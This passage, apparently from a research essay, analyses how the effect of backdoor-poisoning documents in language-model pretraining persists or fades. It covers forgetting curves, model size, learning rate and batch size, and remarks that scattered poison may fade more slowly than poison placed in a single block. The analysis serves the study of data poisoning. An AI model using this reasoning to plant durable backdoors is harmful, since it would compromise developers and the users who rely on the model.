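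The remaining share of the gain fell almost linearly with the logarithm of further training. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the relation they fitted is logarithmic. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 500 billion tokens lost about a quarter of its initial gain for each tenfold increase in further training. If this trend continued, the model would lose the whole gain after about 105 billion tokens of further training. This estimate is very uncertain because they followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure.

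They infer that a model can never learn a fact that recurs at intervals longer than its forgetting time, however long training lasts. The poisoned documents in the largest gibberish run were only about 1 billion tokens apart, well below that limit. If 250 documents were spread over the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, they would be 60 billion tokens apart, much closer to the limit.

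Even far below that limit, the measured curve implies considerable dilution. If every exposure faded along this curve and the remainders added up, 250 documents would leave a strength of about 86 g at the end of 12 billion tokens and 11 g at the end of 260 billion. In the smaller corpus, 100 documents would leave 34 g, which is more than the 11 g left by 250 documents in the larger one, yet the 100 failed and the 250 worked. The model must therefore forget the gibberish rule more slowly than it forgets these facts, or larger models must learn more from each exposure or forget more slowly.

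Newer work supports the general shape of the curve. *FOREVER* (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model on a series of tasks and measured its loss on the earlier ones. That loss rose about seven times faster early in training on new tasks than it did later in that training.

The Llama results do not fit a simple model in which the effects of poisoned examples add up and each fades separately. Suppose a backdoor's strength decays exponentially, with 5% left after 100,000 clean examples. If the poison is spread throughout the dataset, a dataset of 100,000 would then need about three times as many poisoned examples as a dataset of 1,000. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted gives only three or four more. Part of the reason may be that the success rate can fall from 100% to almost nothing while the backdoor's underlying strength falls much less.

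Spacing out repeated examples may also make learning more durable. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that benchmark questions had the largest effect when their copies were spread evenly through training, even compared with copies concentrated near the end. *When to Review* (2026) used a schedule that revisits examples a model is struggling to retain, and recovered older knowledge that ordinary continued pretraining loses. If the same applies to backdoors, poison scattered through a corpus would fade more slowly than poison in a single block.

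### Whether larger models forget more slowly

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* inserted benchmark questions, four times each, into the training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's accuracy on these questions rose by 17 percentage points on average, but the model lost 87% of this gain over the next 25,000 steps. The two models' forgetting curves matched when the larger one had trained on 5.9 times as many further tokens, which is the ratio of their exact parameter counts.

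The estimates of Chang and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less precisely. In all twelve available comparisons between a 1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model after equal amounts of pretraining, the larger model took an estimated 2 to 37 times as long to lose its gain completely, with a median of about 5. The larger model's learning rate was lower, which may explain part of the difference. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also concludes that a model needs enough capacity to learn new material without forgetting the old, though mostly from models with at most 46 million parameters.

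On the Chinchilla-optimal path, the corpus grows in proportion to model size. If forgetting time does too, the gap between 250 evenly spaced documents is the same fraction of the forgetting time in every model, and the backdoor reaches the same multiple of g. Claim (b), that the number of poisoned documents needed stays flat when models and data grow together, would then hold even if claim (a) did not. Slower forgetting could therefore explain why the effects of size and data match, which is a coincidence under the sample-efficiency explanation. However, the evidence for exact proportionality comes from one pair of models.

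Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer a reason for the pattern. They took finished models and measured the loss on every batch the models had trained on, in order, to see which parts of training each had retained best. The main influence on the shape of this curve was the quantity

B / (η × λ × D)

where B is the batch size in tokens and D is the length of the run. This is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. When that fraction was the same, models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters had closely matching curves at 20 tokens per parameter, although the larger took 1,000 times as much computation to train. Retention then depends on how much of the run remains, instead of on a fixed number of tokens. However, the curves describe ordinary training text, and nobody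 has measured one for a backdoor.

The pattern may not extend to models trained far past the Chinchilla-optimal point. Bergsma and colleagues found that models trained on more tokens per parameter retained less of any one batch. *Power Lines* (2025) proposes that the best averaging window for such models is also a smaller fraction of the run. If developers adopt this, early data will count for less. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, a 124-million-parameter model was trained on some questions 144 times, but it kept no advantage on them after training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text. The paper warns that models may forget random strings or other unusual text differently, and a trigger could well be such text.

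### Unreported settings in the gibberish runs

Souly and colleagues do not report the learning rates or batch sizes for the four model sizes they pretrained. Developers often change both with model size, and either change could hide an effect of size or make dilution look weaker than it is.

In the OLMo models that Chang and colleagues used, the learning rate after about 500 billion tokens was 0.000379 for the smaller model and 0.000237 for the larger. By the rough square-root relation from GPT-3.5, a drop that large would raise the number of poisoned examples needed by about a quarter. If the larger gibberish models also had lower learning rates, each poisoned step would have had less effect on them. Larger models could then be better at learning from poisoned examples even though the number needed stayed the same across sizes.

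There is some evidence of such an advantage. When Chang and colleagues trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models at the same learning rate, the larger one gained more from each exposure. Pretraining a single model for longer, from about 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, did not increase its gain per exposure. The comparison between model sizes supports sample efficiency more directly than average loss on ordinary text does.

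A larger batch has two opposing effects. It gives each poisoned document less weight, which would also hide any advantage that comes from model size, but it reduces the number of steps between poisoned documents. To take hypothetical batch sizes, suppose the smallest model used 0.5 million tokens per batch and the largest used 4 million. The poisoned documents would then be 96 steps apart for the smallest model and 260 for the largest, so a 22-fold difference in tokens between documents would become a less than threefold difference in steps.

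Forgetting seems to follow training steps more closely than tokens. Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with batches one sixteenth the size. The model gained more from each exposure, but the estimated amount of training before it lost the whole gain fell from about 105 billion tokens to 3 billion. In steps, it fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. If the larger models in the gibberish experiment used larger batches, their extra clean text added fewer steps, and so fewer chances to erase the backdoor, than the number of tokens suggests. The number of poisoned examples needed might then stay flat partly because of how developers usually scale their training settings. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the smallest and largest runs with the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay.
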